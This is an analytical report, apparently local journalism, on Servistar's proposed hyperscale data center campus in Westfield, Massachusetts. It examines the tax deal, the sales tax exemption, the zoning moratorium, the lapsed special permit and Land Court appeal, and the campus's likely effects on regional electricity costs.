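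The $6.4 million is more than 80% below every one of these estimates. It would match ordinary taxation only if assessors had valued the $2.7 billion campus at about 6% of its cost. But Markley's payments in Lowell are only about $1.70 per square foot per year, while payments in Westfield would start at $2.19 for a building at full value. By that measure Westfield did no worse than Lowell, although Lowell gave its discount for half as long.

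### Idle land

The first argument for accepting such a discount was the condition of the land. Three projects had already failed there, and most of the site was vacant. At the contract's rate, the land alone would bring in about $122,000 a year, so even Servistar's first payment would be four times as much. Humason told the council that the absence of trucks, traffic and pollution had also interested him.

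This comparison assumes that nobody would build a data center there at the ordinary tax rate. Servistar's Erik Bartone defended that assumption, telling councilors that the industry was absent from the region for a reason and would not come without "a cooperative partnership", and that the city was not putting $2.7 billion at risk. If he was right, Westfield would never have received the $35 million or more a year that it agreed to forgo, and the $6.4 million is a gain.

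Electricity prices may have mattered more than the tax discount in deciding whether the campus was built. Adam Winstanley, a commercial developer who considered another data center site in Westfield in 2024, told The Shoestring that he gave up because of electricity. He said operators look for power at 5 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while New England averages about 24. A large customer on a transmission line would pay less than that average. Still, at full load, each extra five cents per kilowatt-hour would cost the campus $120 million a year, which is more than even the highest estimate of the property tax on the $2.7 billion campus without the discount. So even a discount that was very large for Westfield could have been too small to get the campus built.

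### Jobs

Servistar forecast that the campus, once fully built, would create over 400 permanent jobs, with average salaries above $100,000, and more than 1,200 indirect jobs. The permanent figure is plausible. Markley employs about 100 people in Lowell, and the same ratio of staff to floor space would give Westfield nearly 800, though a campus leased to one or two very large tenants would probably need fewer people per square foot.

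The draft contract doesn't guarantee the 400 jobs, though. If the ordinary tax were $35 million, the city would be giving up about $71,000 a year per job. Westfield's planned Turnpike Industrial Park nearby, by contrast, was supposed to bring 1,100 permanent jobs and $1.3 million a year in property tax. A second industrial park would be the better choice for jobs, though the city might still prefer the data centers if it mainly wants revenue.

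The draft contracts differ on the number of construction jobs. The draft with the city lists about 1,800 for the whole project, while the draft with the state lists 1,800 for each of the ten buildings. The Planning Board used the state version. Adding those jobs up to 18,000 would be a mistake, because many of the same electricians and pipefitters would move from one building to the next. For a union local, more than a decade of steady work may matter more than the total. Salois complained that the company had not guaranteed any of the work to local firms or residents. The 20% hiring pledge that followed committed the company only to try to reach that share.

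### Revenue for the utility

The Planning Board expected Westfield Gas and Electric (WG&E) to earn substantial revenue from providing the campus with "wholesale electricity services", natural gas and a large fiber-optic network. It thought this would also lower costs for other customers. Tom Flaherty, the utility's manager, told the council in 2021 that WG&E was "100 percent behind this project".

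It is uncertain how much WG&E would earn from electricity. The campus would have its own substation, connected to transmission lines owned by Eversource, a private utility. Servistar told the mayor's office in 2026 that it would be an "Independent Customer" with no direct connection to WG&E's distribution system, according to WAMC. The company offered this as reassurance that other customers' bills would not rise, but the separation may also limit what WG&E can charge for. The gas and fiber sales are more certain, because WG&E would have to build those connections.

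### No deadline to build

The 40-year term starts when the first data center opens, but the contract sets no deadline for Servistar to open one. The city can end the agreement if the company misses a payment, becomes insolvent or makes a major change to its permits without approval, but the contract does not list failure to build as a reason. The Shoestring found that Boston, working under the same state law, reserves the right to rescind its approval if construction does not begin within a year.

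The land stays under ordinary taxation until the first building opens, so in that respect the delay costs Westfield little. But the $60 value and the $36.55 rate also stay frozen until then. If the first building opened in 2031, Servistar would start from the figures it proposed in 2021. The payments would be about 24% higher by then if the annual increases had run from the beginning.

The agreement is not yet in effect. The state housing office told The Shoestring in 2025 that the project still lacked some of the federal, state and local approvals it needed. The state had also dissolved Servistar Realties LLC at the end of 2024 for failing to file annual reports. The Secretary of the Commonwealth's office said the dissolution would not by itself change a municipal tax agreement as long as the company was reinstated. The draft left the company free to wait and gave the city no date after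 which it could reopen the terms.

### How hard the city bargained

Dave Flaherty, who had run an IT business for years, was the council's most persistent critic of the deal. He called it "ridiculous" in an interview with The Shoestring and said the developers had presented it as "take it or leave it". Ralph Figy, the Finance Committee chair, who supported the deal, used the same words at the October 18 meeting to describe what the city had been told. Flaherty said state officials had confirmed to him that the council had full authority to negotiate or refuse.

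The council barely used that authority. At the October 18 meeting, Flaherty tried to split the Planning Board's findings into separate votes and lost, 10 to 2. He had 13 more amendments ready, but the chair did not recognize him. Three days later he had 20 motions on the agenda, but the agreement passed easily. Councilors had a 299-page application to study in that time.

In September 2021, Servistar's Paul Corey told the Planning Board that Connecticut was planning 30-year property and sales tax incentives, and that the company needed local approvals on "an aggressive timeline". Humason acknowledged that the city had worried about becoming a pawn against projects in Connecticut, but he had come to believe the deal was good for Westfield. Flaherty said some councilors suspected that Servistar was using Westfield to get better terms elsewhere.

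Those suspicions remain unproven, and a small city can't easily test whether a developer would leave. But Servistar improved its offer within two weeks, after the Planning Board asked for amenities, which suggests the terms were less fixed than Figy had heard. A deadline would have been a better request than $150,000, because a company that intended to build would have given up almost nothing by agreeing to one.

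### The 2024 sales tax exemption

Servistar also wanted relief from the state. In 2021 Connecticut exempted data centers from its sales tax and Massachusetts did not. Representative Kelly Pease of Westfield began filing bills for an exemption in 2022, with Senator John Velis of Westfield sponsoring the Senate version and Representative Michael Finn of West Springfield as a cosponsor in the House. It became law in November 2024, according to Green Energy Consumers Alliance's *What is Massachusetts Doing About Data Centers?*

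To qualify, a data center must be new, cover more than 100,000 square feet and involve over $10 million in spending, The Shoestring reported. The exemption covers eligible purchases for both construction and operation, according to the Massachusetts Municipal Association. Including operating purchases matters because tenants replace servers every few years. Daley estimated that the exemption could save operators up to $30 million a year on equipment. At the state's 6.25% sales tax, a $30 million saving implies purchases of $480 million a year. The saving would be about as large as the local property tax discount under the Lowell estimate.

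State disclosure reports reviewed by The Shoestring show that only Servistar and Westmass reported lobbying on the exemption in 2022, both through the Boston firm Smith, Costello & Crawford. Servistar paid the firm $180,000 between 2022 and 2024. Bartone's company DBS Energy had earlier paid the same firm $145,000 to lobby state offices about a project in western Massachusetts. Westmass spent $352,000 on lobbying from 2021 to 2024, though not necessarily all on the exemption. By 2024, Amazon was also lobbying on the exemption.

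The reports show that the law's early backers had a particular campus in mind. Pease said in 2022 that the language would "allow for hyperscale data centers in Westfield". The reports do not show that the money changed anyone's vote, and Pease's spokesperson said the city council had asked him to cosponsor the bill. The Shoestring also reported that a political committee with donors in the data center business spent more than $21,000 supporting Pease in 2020. That spending is weak evidence about this campus because it came before Servistar brought its plan to Westfield.

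Dave Flaherty also objected to the exemption. He told The Shoestring that a company such as the insurer MassMutual, which runs its own servers, could pay full tax on a million-dollar machine that a large new data center would buy tax-free for the same use.

Daley told The Boston Globe in 2024 that "none of this would have moved forward" without the incentives, but the campus made no visible progress even with them. John Fonfara, a Connecticut state senator and one of Servistar's three members, said in March 2025 that the project had been dead for two years because it lacked financing.

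### Healey's halt and her September order

On June 25, 2026, Governor Healey announced that she was halting exemption applications (Massachusetts Governor's Office, *Governor Healey Halts Data Center Tax Incentive and Calls for Strict Guardrails*, 2026). She had set out her conditions in a radio interview that month, saying "you can't suck energy off the grid and hurt other ratepayers" and you can't harm the environment, especially water. GBH's *Healey slams brakes on data center tax incentives* (2026) reports that Healey was seeking a second term and had also embraced the AI industry.

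Along with the halt, the Healey-Driscoll Administration issued a framework that was not legally binding. In it, the administration said it expects developers to bring their own clean energy, avoid raising other customers' costs and contribute to the local economy. It also described data centers as a source of construction jobs and property tax revenue, so the aim was to set conditions for the industry rather than keep it out.

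In September Healey went further with an executive order. Pending data centers must now reach a community benefits agreement with their host community, in line with state standards, before state permitting can begin, according to GBH's *Data centers will be subjected to local approvals under Healey order* (2026). The order also blocks non-disclosure agreements between data centers and state agencies, but not those with city officials, which Andy Montanaro asked Westfield's council to block in July.

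Servistar planned to apply for state environmental review in January 2022 but had not done so by December 2025. If it still has not applied, the order probably covers its campus. Westfield could then negotiate again and ask for a construction deadline or guaranteed local jobs. The order would not by itself reopen the payment formula.

### Velis and the Senate energy bill

Velis had sponsored the exemption, but in 2026 he supported the moratorium. He filed an amendment to the Senate's energy bill to write a similar pause into law, then backed another proposal, Amendment 162, which passed. He told WAMC that the subject had been changing even over the previous three months. He said that data centers elsewhere had cost far more than their developers first said, and that residents in some places were left to pay, which he found "horrifying".

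The Senate passed the bill, S.3143, 32 to 8 (Ferland, 2026, *As AI boom reaches Massachusetts, state lawmakers push for strict data center*). The bill would turn most of the expectations in Healey's framework into legal requirements. Green Energy Consumers Alliance wanted the bill to go further. Neither the framework nor the amendment rules out fossil-fuel backup generators, so a developer could meet both and still install rows of diesel engines, as Servistar plans to do.

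The bill then went to a conference committee, where members of the House and Senate try to agree on a single text. On November 24 the main negotiators were warning that the talks could fail, Wolman (2026) reported in *'We're at a sensitive moment'*. They had until January 5, 2027, to reach a deal, according to Canary Media's *Time is running out for Massachusetts' big energy affordability bill*. The legislature had still not approved the bill on December 3, when Garcia (2026) urged it to act before the session ended, in *Massachusetts Needs to Stop Debating and Address the Energy Affordability Crisis Now*.

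If the talks fail, Amendment 162 will fail too and the 2024 exemption will remain law. Only the governor's decision would then block new applications, and she or a successor could reverse it without a vote.

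## Whether the moratorium reaches the campus already approved

Paul Corey of Servistar asked on June 18 whether the moratorium applied to his company's campus. Kristen Mello told him that new zoning is not retroactive, The Reminder reported. She said an approved permit stays approved, but whether the company had used it in time and in the right way was a separate issue that the council would not discuss that night.

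Jay Vinskey, the city planner, wrote more cautiously after the Planning Board's hearing that the moratorium would not affect Servistar's zoning approval "as long as the permit is valid". The Shoestring added a one-word paragraph, "Maybe", after reporting the officials' position.

That doubt was reasonable, because under state law a permit holder who waits too long to build first loses protection from new zoning rules and later loses the permit itself. Servistar's first deadline passed in 2022. In October 2026 the Planning Board refused to extend the second, and the company has challenged the refusal in court.

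### The 12-month limit on protection from new zoning

Mello's rule comes from section 6 of the Zoning Act, chapter 40A of the General Laws. Under that section, a zoning amendment does not apply to a building permit or special permit that a city issued before it first published notice of the hearing on the amendment. Westfield had to publish its notice at least 14 days before the Planning Board's hearing on June 16, 2026. The board granted Servistar's special permit on October 19, 2021, so the permit meets that condition.

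But section 6 also requires a city's zoning ordinance to make construction under a permit conform to later amendments unless the work begins within a set period of at most 12 months from the date of the permit. Before 2016 the maximum was six months. The builder must then finish the work as continuously and quickly as reasonable. Without such a limit, an owner could get a permit, leave the land idle and ignore any zoning changes the city made in the meantime.

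Servistar's 12 months ended no later than October 19, 2022, and the company has still not broken ground. It never planned to start that early. Its chief executive, Erik Bartone, told BusinessWest that he hoped to get state approvals by mid-2022 and break ground in 2023 (O'Brien, 2021). On the night the Planning Board approved the permit, he gave fall 2023 as the start date, according to The Westfield News. Even on that schedule, the company would have started about a year too late to keep its protection.

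Read literally, the proviso allows Westfield to apply the moratorium to the campus even while the permit is valid. Servistar could answer that the proviso only tells cities what to put in their ordinances, so if Westfield's ordinance lacked the clause, no local rule took the company's protection away. The city would reply that it can't give developers extra rights by leaving out something state law requires. The text of the Zoning Act doesn't settle this.

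Servistar could also rely on the moratorium's wording. If the measure only stops the city from accepting new applications, a company that already holds a special permit might be free to go ahead, although it would still have to apply for a building permit. Massachusetts courts rarely hold a city to its officials' informal statements about zoning, but a judge might treat Mello's answer to Corey as evidence of what the council meant.

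A developer can have three years to start building but only one year of protection from zoning changes. The two limits are compatible. For the remaining two years, the permit still saves the developer from having to apply again, but the developer takes the risk that the zoning will change. A court would probably read the statute that way.

Someone would have to raise the question of whether the moratorium covers the campus, and in June city officials showed no sign of wanting to. A neighbor could ask the building inspector to deny the campus a building permit, then appeal if the inspector issued one. Servistar doesn't have a building permit yet, so there is nothing to challenge. For the same reason, the city can't yet act on Richard Labrie's idea that it could suspend or revoke the campus's building permit during the moratorium.

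In his message, Vinskey also described the special permit as being "for phase 1". Servistar planned ten buildings over 12 to 18 years, and Vinskey did not say how many are in that phase. If the later phases need separate special permits, the moratorium and any permanent ordinance could apply to much of the campus, whatever happens to the 2021 permit.

### Why the permit expired in October 2026

Under Section 9 of the Zoning Act, the city's ordinance sets how long a special permit lasts, up to three years. A permit for construction lapses if the holder has not begun building by the end of that period, "except for good cause". Vinskey described the deadline as the date by which Servistar had to pull a building permit.

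The permit's three-year period would have ended on October 19, 2024, but a statewide extension added two years. The Shoestring was probably wrong to attribute the extension to the COVID-19 pandemic. The state's 2020 pandemic law preserved permits in effect on March 10, 2020, and Servistar got its permit 19 months later, after the state of emergency had ended.

Chapter 238 of the Acts of 2024, a broad economic development law, contains the extension that fits the dates. It added two years to most development approvals in effect at any time between January 1, 2023, and January 1, 2025. The same law created the sales tax exemption for data centers, for which Servistar had lobbied. It took effect when Governor Healey signed it on November 20, 2024, according to *Qualified Data Center Purchases Now Eligible for Massachusetts Sales and Use Tax* (2025), a summary of the exemption by the law firm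 Morgan Lewis.

Healey signed the law 32 days after Servistar's permit would have expired. The permit still qualified for the extension because it had been in effect for most of the period the law covered. Without the extension, Servistar would have needed to show good cause in the fall of 2024, well before data centers drew crowds to the council chamber. The Planning Board might have been more willing then to agree that Servistar had good cause.

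| Date | Deadline |
|---|---|
| October 19, 2022 | Last day to begin construction and keep protection from new zoning |
| October 19, 2024 | Original expiry of the special permit |
| October 19, 2026 | Expiry after the statewide extension |
| October 19, 2029 | Expiry if the Planning Board had added the three years Servistar wanted |

The extra two years probably didn't restore Servistar's protection from new zoning. The company could argue that the legislature extended the whole permit, including every right that originally came with it. But the protection ended in October 2022, before the period covered by the 2024 law began, and it is hard to extend a right that has already expired.

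### What Servistar did after 2021

The Zoning Act does not define good cause, so the Planning Board had to use its judgment. A sensible approach is to ask whether something outside the developer's control prevented construction, and whether the developer did what it could in the meantime.

Servistar's withdrawal from the grid study is the strongest evidence against it. Bartone had told the Planning Board that site work would begin with a high-voltage utility yard and an accessory building to connect with Eversource's lines. That first stage depended on the study, but the company withdrew in February 2022, four months after getting the permit.

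Tom Flaherty, who manages the city's utility, told The Shoestring in 2025 that rejoining the queue and completing the study would take at least two years. In the summer of 2026 he estimated about five years for the study and a new substation together. A five-year wait is a problem for any developer of a large data center, because a special permit lasts only three years. If Servistar had stayed in the study and the work had taken five years from February 2022, the site would have had power in early 2027, a few months after even the extended permit expired.

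A planning board should therefore be generous to a developer who is waiting for a grid connection. Servistar would have had a good argument if it had still been waiting, but it left the queue more than four years before the permit expired.

The environmental permits are a similar case. Servistar had not filed for state environmental review by December 2025, and Vinskey wrote in June 2026 that the project was not "shovel ready" because the company had not sought any wetlands permits. A developer without a power supply can have a good reason to put off wetlands permits, because a Massachusetts wetlands approval normally lasts three years and could easily need renewing before work starts. That reason is less convincing for the state review, which Servistar had planned to begin within three months of getting its special permit.

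The company's dissolution, which The Shoestring dated first to the end of 2024 and later to 2025, also counts against it. A dissolved company may only sell its assets and wind up its affairs until the state reinstates it. The Shoestring reported that Bartone considered the lapse a minor technicality that would not affect the project. Reinstatement is indeed usually routine, but an annual report is a short form, and missing two in a row suggests that nobody was doing much work on the $2.7 billion project.

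The permit the city mailed came back marked "refused," but that is weak evidence because the carrier may have had an old address. As of December 2025, the developers had not been in contact with the city since, which is stronger evidence.

Servistar also seems to have lost control of part of its site. In 2021 it had contracts to acquire 15 parcels from 10 owners, according to The Westfield News. On June 18, 2026, the day of the council's hearing, Adam Clarke, a local resident who owns a construction company, bought one of the lots, at 191 Servistar Industrial Way. Clarke told The Shoestring he had no idea it was part of the proposed campus.

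Losing one lot might not ruin the project, especially if that lot is outside phase 1. But Servistar had spent a year negotiating with the owners. If the other contracts have also expired, the company will have to negotiate again, this time with owners who know what it wants to build.

### The case for good cause

Servistar could say it was waiting for the sales tax exemption, and that it spent the permit's original term trying to remove the main obstacle to the project. Jeff Daley of Westmass, the company's consultant, told The Boston Globe in 2024 that data center operators "won't even look at Massachusetts" without such an exemption. Servistar applied for its permit in 2021 and spent the next three years lobbying for the exemption, which it got in November 2024.

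It would be unfair to treat those three years as complete neglect, since a large campus is not worth starting without tenants. Daley also told the Globe that Servistar was in talks with several potential anchor tenants.

But Massachusetts had no exemption when Servistar applied for its permit, so the company knew about the problem from the beginning. The argument also doesn't explain why Servistar didn't apply for a wetlands permit during the 19 months the exemption was available, from November 2024 until Healey halted applications in June 2026. The company had an extended permit during that time, and demand for AI computing was very strong. In August 2025 Daley told NBC Boston that pre-development work could begin within six months, but by December he was telling The Shoestring that Westmass was no longer under contract.

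John Fonfara, the Servistar member who called the project dead in March 2025, gave a simpler explanation, a lack of financing, and said he was no longer involved. A board could accept trouble raising money as good cause, since interest rates are outside a developer's control, but the claim would be more persuasive if Servistar had kept its cheaper applications moving.

Michael Roeder, the resident who criticized Servistar's record before the July 6 vote, accepted that the company had a legal right to ask for more time. "They never did anything to justify coming back here, in my view," he said, according to The Reminder. He said the developers had spent almost $700,000, which is a lot for a small partnership but about 0.03% of the project's 2021 price.

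On the public evidence, the case for a three-year extension was weak. A one-year extension would have been easier to defend if the board had required Servistar to rejoin the grid study and file for state environmental review within six months. A serious developer could have met those conditions, and if Servistar had not, its permit would have lapsed in 2027.

### The September rally and the October refusal

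Servistar had not yet asked for an extension as the council prepared for its final vote on the moratorium. With the Planning Board's decision approaching, tradesmen who supported the campus far outnumbered its opponents at the September 15 rally. Paleologopoulos reported on both the dispute and a University of Massachusetts poll, which found that people nationwide were mostly unenthusiastic about having huge data centers near their homes.

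Good cause depends on why Servistar had not started, not on whether people want the campus, so the rally and the poll had little bearing on it. A board that refused an extension because data centers were unpopular would have given the company good grounds for appeal. The tradesmen would have helped Servistar more with a letter from a contractor or tenant who was ready to begin.

The Planning Board had refused the extension by October 14, a few days before the permit was due to expire. The vote was unanimous, Porter reported, and the board cited a lack of good cause. The board had also granted the permit unanimously in 2021. The two decisions are compatible because the board was deciding in 2021 whether a data center was suitable for the site, and in 2026 whether the company had an adequate reason for not building it.

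*Westfield Planning Board denies permit extension for hyperscale data center project* (Bishop, 2026) slightly overstates the case in saying that the campus now had "no path forward" without an extension. Servistar could appeal, and a developer whose permit lapses can normally apply for a new one.

Officials were right in June that the moratorium did not cancel the permit. But whatever the correct reading of section 6, the moratorium still affected the campus by making the loss of that permit much more serious. Ordinarily, a developer who is refused an extension can file a new application. In October 2026 the city was not accepting any, so the refusal shut Servistar out until July 2027.

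### The Land Court appeal

On November 4, Servistar filed a complaint in the Land Court, a state court that hears real estate and zoning disputes, through its lawyer, Seth N. Stratton of Fitzgerald Law in East Longmeadow. Porter reported that the complaint names the members of the Planning Board. Naming them is normal in a zoning appeal and does not mean Servistar is seeking damages from them personally.

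An early issue could be whether Servistar appealed on time. Section 17 of the Zoning Act gives a developer 20 days to appeal after the board files its decision with the city clerk, so the November 4 complaint was on time only if the board filed on October 15 or later. Courts enforce this deadline strictly, and if Servistar missed it, the case could end without a ruling on good cause.

If the case goes ahead, the judge will hear the evidence afresh and make independent findings of fact, so Servistar can offer documents and explanations that the board never saw. Even if the judge would have granted the extension, the judge must uphold the refusal unless it rests on a legally untenable ground or is unreasonable, whimsical, capricious or arbitrary.

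Given its record since 2021, Servistar will find it hard to show that no reasonable board could have refused. It has a better chance if it can find a legal error. For example, the board might have treated a finished grid study as mandatory, which section 9 does not, or relied on general opposition to data centers. Porter reported that the board refused for lack of good cause, which is the correct test.

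The lawsuit probably does not keep the permit in force while the case is pending. Under section 9, time spent on an appeal doesn't count toward the permit's term, but that rule mainly helps an owner who cannot safely build while somebody else is challenging the permit. Servistar's term ended 16 days before it sued. If Servistar wins, a judge could treat the permit as if it had never lapsed, but until then a building inspector would have good reason to turn the company away.

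No ruling had come by early December 2026, and one could take a long time. In a recent Land Court case over a planning board's refusal of a solar permit, the developer sued in December 2021, lost in August 2023, and then appealed. At that pace, Servistar would get its first ruling in mid-2028, about a year after the moratorium is due to expire. The Land Court has a faster session for large developments, and the campus is big enough to qualify.

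### What happens if Servistar wins

A judge who ruled for Servistar could order an extension or send the request back to the Planning Board with instructions. The full three-year extension, counted from the old deadline, would give the company until October 2029 to begin construction on phase 1. It would still need wetlands permits, a state environmental review and a grid connection. It would probably also need a community benefits agreement with Westfield under Healey's September order.

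Flaherty estimates that the power would not arrive until about 2031. Servistar could legally start building before then, but lenders would be reluctant to finance a data center that might go without electricity for two years.

By the time of a ruling, Westfield may have replaced the moratorium with a permanent ordinance, which might keep data centers away from the aquifer or limit diesel generators. Servistar would probably have to comply, even with a valid permit, because it did not begin construction within the 12-month limit in section 6, which ended in October 2022.

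The company could argue that a court-ordered extension counts as a new permit, with another 12 months of protection. That could easily backfire, because Section 6 protects only permits that a city issued before it published notice of the hearing on the new rules. A permit that counted as new in 2028 would be too late for protection from a 2027 ordinance.

Winning would still help Servistar by sparing it a new application and giving it something to show investors or a buyer. The city and the company could also settle, perhaps on a shorter extension with fixed dates for the grid study and environmental filings. Westfield would give up little in such a settlement, as long as it explicitly required the campus to follow whatever permanent rules the council adopts.

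### What happens if Servistar loses

If Servistar loses, its permit will be treated as having lapsed on October 19, 2026, and anyone who wants to build the campus will need a new one. The city will not accept applications until the first week of July 2027, or later if it extends the moratorium. A developer who filed on the first possible day might have a permit by about December 2027, assuming the usual 65 days for a hearing and 90 more for a decision.

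Under section 6, the rules that apply to a new permit depend on when the city issues it, not on the date of the application. If Westfield published notice of a hearing on its permanent ordinance while the board was still considering the application, and then adopted the ordinance, the new rules would apply to the permit. So Mello's committee has until slightly after the moratorium expires in July 2027, but relying on those extra months would be risky because the ordinance would still need a two-thirds vote in the council.

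Landowners could also use another part of section 6 to avoid the new rules. If an owner submits a subdivision plan, notifies the city clerk and later wins approval, the zoning in force when the plan was submitted governs the land for eight years after the approval. An owner who submitted a plan after the moratorium ended but before the city adopted a permanent ordinance could lock in today's zoning, which has no special standards for data centers.

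It is harder to say which rules would apply if a plan were submitted during the moratorium. The city would argue that the moratorium is part of the zoning the owner locked in. The owner would argue that the moratorium's expiry date is locked in too, so only the old rules would apply after July 2027. To try this, Servistar would need the cooperation of the parcels' owners and a plan that meets the city's subdivision rules. Westfield can avoid the dispute by adopting permanent rules before anyone submits a plan.

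## Whether a data center raises other people's electricity bills

A large new electricity user can raise other people's bills in three ways. The local utility may have to build wires and substations, the region may have to expand its high-voltage transmission network, and the extra demand may push up the price of power itself. Servistar's answer to the concern about local costs is good, but it doesn't address the regional costs, which neighboring towns would share with Westfield.

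### How much electricity the campus would use

Each building would draw 18 to 42 megawatts, so ten would draw 180 to 420 megawatts, about two to five times Westfield's 85-megawatt peak demand.

Servistar never proposed either extreme. Its planned mix of buildings comes to 274 megawatts, or 3.2 times the city's peak.

These figures count only the computing equipment, not cooling, lighting or losses in the power equipment. The Shoestring said the campus would draw four to five times as much power as the city, which implies a total of 340 to 425 megawatts, or 24% to 55% more than the 274 megawatts for computing alone. Four times is plausible with that overhead, but five times would require an inefficient cooling system or a bigger campus than the one Servistar described. The same article put the campus at ten times the 30-megawatt data center in Boston, or 300 megawatts, which would be only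 3.5 times the city's peak.

Actual use would probably be lower than the maximum. Victoria Rojo, who supervises load forecasting at ISO New England, the regional grid operator, reports in *Update on Large Loads in the 2026 Load Forecast* (2026) that some large users draw as little as 40% to 50% of what they request and others as much as 80% to 90%. Her forecast assumes 70% for data centers. At that rate, a campus that requested 340 megawatts would draw 238, still nearly three times Westfield's peak.

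### Local wires and the "Independent Customer"

Servistar promised the mayor's office that, as an "Independent Customer" with no direct link to WG&E's distribution system, it would have "no negative impact on existing customer electricity services or costs", WAMC reported.

This argument is sound for local wires. The campus's own substation would take power from Eversource's 115,000-volt lines, and transformers would lower it to 34,500 volts for a loop connecting the buildings. WG&E's neighborhood lines would carry none of this power, so the utility would not need to strengthen them to serve the campus.

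Tom Flaherty, WG&E's manager, told The Shoestring that Servistar would pay for the substation, which would cost millions of dollars. The regional grid operator's tariff, its rulebook of rates and terms, also requires a customer to pay for any transmission facilities that serve it alone, according to *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). The order was issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power.

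The main local risk is that other customers might have to cover debt for the substation. This could happen if WG&E borrowed the money, planned to recover it through Servistar's monthly bills, and the campus then closed early or never filled up. WG&E could avoid most of that risk by requiring payment in advance or a bank guarantee.

Even if the campus had separate wires, WG&E would probably buy transmission service for it, since Flaherty said the utility would have to complete the grid study on Servistar's behalf. The regional charges would then go to WG&E first, and its other customers would avoid paying them only if a contract passed all of them on to Servistar.

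### What the grid study involves

The interconnection study has to come before the substation, because it shows what the regional network needs for the campus to draw power safely.

Under the current rules, the utility applies to ISO New England for transmission service. If the request needs a full study, the utility signs an agreement, pays deposits and supplies technical data. Engineers then model the new load together with proposed power plants and other requests in a group called a cluster. They check whether any line would overload, whether voltages would stay within limits, and how the grid would behave after a short circuit or the sudden loss of a large load. If the network needs upgrades, they do a second study to determine the equipment and cost before construction begins.

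Servistar withdrew from this process, so nobody knows what upgrades the campus would require. The company promised that the campus would not affect other customers' costs, but it made that promise before the study that could test it.

### Regional transmission costs

When serving a new user requires an upgrade to the regional network, the tariff generally assigns the cost to the utility or other customer that requested the service. If several requests in a cluster create the need, the customers that made them split the cost, mostly in proportion to each request's impact.

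FERC nevertheless made a preliminary finding in June that New England's rules do too little to prevent cost shifting. The tariff has no standard agreement that makes a large user responsible for the costs of serving it. The public also has no single place to look up which upgrades a large user needs and what they cost. If a transmission company puts those costs into its general rates, customers across the region pay part of them.

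The campus would also have to help pay for the existing network, which could lower other people's bills. ISO New England adds up the transmission owners' annual costs for the regional lines and divides the total by the average of the region's twelve monthly peaks. Each utility pays that rate based on its customers' demand at the time of the peak.

Suppose the network costs $3 billion a year and the monthly peaks average 20,000 megawatts. Each megawatt then costs $150,000 a year. If a 300-megawatt campus connects and the network needs no new equipment, customers split the same $3 billion across 20,300 megawatts. The rate falls to about $147,800, which saves everyone else 1.5%. If the campus also added $45 million a year to the shared costs, the saving would disappear, and a larger addition would raise other customers' rates.

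The campus could reduce its share of the network's cost by switching to batteries or on-site generators during the peak hour each month. It would then use the network nearly all year while paying for much less of it. Some discount would be fair if planners could rely on the campus to do this, because they could build a smaller network. But other customers would have to cover the amount the campus avoided paying for existing lines. A group of New England's public utilities raised a similar concern with FERC, warning that data centers that share a grid connection with a power plant might avoid transmission and other wholesale charges.

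### What data centers did to prices in PJM

The campus would get its power from the same regional market as everyone else, wherever its substation stood. Higher demand requires running plants that cost more to operate, which raises the wholesale price of energy for all buyers.

Demand also affects the price of capacity, which power plants are paid separately for promising to be available when the grid needs them most. The grid operator forecasts peak demand and holds an auction to buy enough capacity to meet it. Utilities pay according to their customers' share of the peak, so a new data center pays for its own capacity. But the auction sets one price for everyone in an area, so even a 1% increase in forecast demand can raise what all the other customers pay.

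The best evidence comes from PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. The prices in the table are from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The last column shows what a utility would pay at each price for 85 megawatts, Westfield's peak demand, not counting the extra reserves that utilities also have to pay for.

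| Delivery year | PJM price per megawatt-day | Cost of 85 megawatts for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | $0.9 million |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $8.4 million |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $10.2 million |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $10.3 million |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | $10.1 million |

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated how much of this is due to data centers by comparing the auction results with what capacity would have cost without their demand. Joseph Bowring, the firm's president, told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the latest auction. Without them the total would have been $10.1 billion, so data centers raised it by 62%. Over four auctions, the estimate is $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion.

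Customers paid most of this extra cost for data centers that were not yet running. After the previous auction, the monitor attributed $21.3 billion over three auctions to forecast data center demand above existing levels, Utility Dive reported. Bowring's later figures imply a total of $23.1 billion for data centers in the same three auctions, which would mean that more than 90% of the extra cost came from growth that PJM expected.

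The estimates describe the cost of capacity at auction, but many customers don't pay the full auction price because their utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts. PJM (2025) made this point about its auction for 2027/2028. The price in that auction reached a cap, and the auction still fell 6,623 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement, so the price would have been higher without the cap.

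Slow construction of power plants was also partly to blame. New Jersey state investigators found that obstacles outside the market were holding back new supply, and that uncertainty about data center growth made investment less attractive. If developers could have built plants as quickly as PJM raised its demand forecasts, the same data centers would have cost other customers much less.

A price jump like PJM's in 2025 would cost Westfield's utility, WG&E, about $7.5 million more a year if it bought all 85 megawatts at auction. That is more than the finished Servistar campus would pay under its tax agreement, which is $6.4 million a year before later increases. WG&E's customers would pay less than $7.5 million if the utility had secured part of its supply at fixed prices.

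### How different New England is

The Servistar campus could not cause a jump of that size by itself. PJM expects its summer peak to grow 17%, from 156,000 megawatts in 2026 to 183,000 by 2030. New England's peak is about 30,000 megawatts, so the campus's 340 megawatts would add a little over 1%.

New England also has few other large projects on the way. In May, the region's grid operator, ISO New England, published its first forecast of large loads, described in *ISO-NE establishes forecast framework for data centers, other ‘large loads’* (2026). Only two proposals had reached formal study, and together they could draw at most 285 megawatts. The operator expects them to add about 110 megawatts to peak demand in the 2030s.

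*Final Draft 2026 Large Load Forecast* (Rojo, 2026) lists two projects, a 200-megawatt data center in northeastern Massachusetts and an 85-megawatt electrification project in Connecticut. Their combined 285 megawatts is more than a quarter below the preliminary total of 395 megawatts from a month earlier, in February. Large projects come and go quickly, so counting every proposal at full size would badly overstate demand.

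Rojo therefore discounts them. She counts a project that has just signed a study agreement at 60% of its requested size, and multiplies that by 70% if it is a data center. The Servistar campus is not in the forecast because it has no study agreement. If it signed one for 274 megawatts, it would count as about 115 megawatts, which would roughly double what large loads add to the region's expected peak. If it ran constantly at 274 megawatts, it would use about 2,400 gigawatt-hours a year, three times the forecast for all large loads in the early 2030s.

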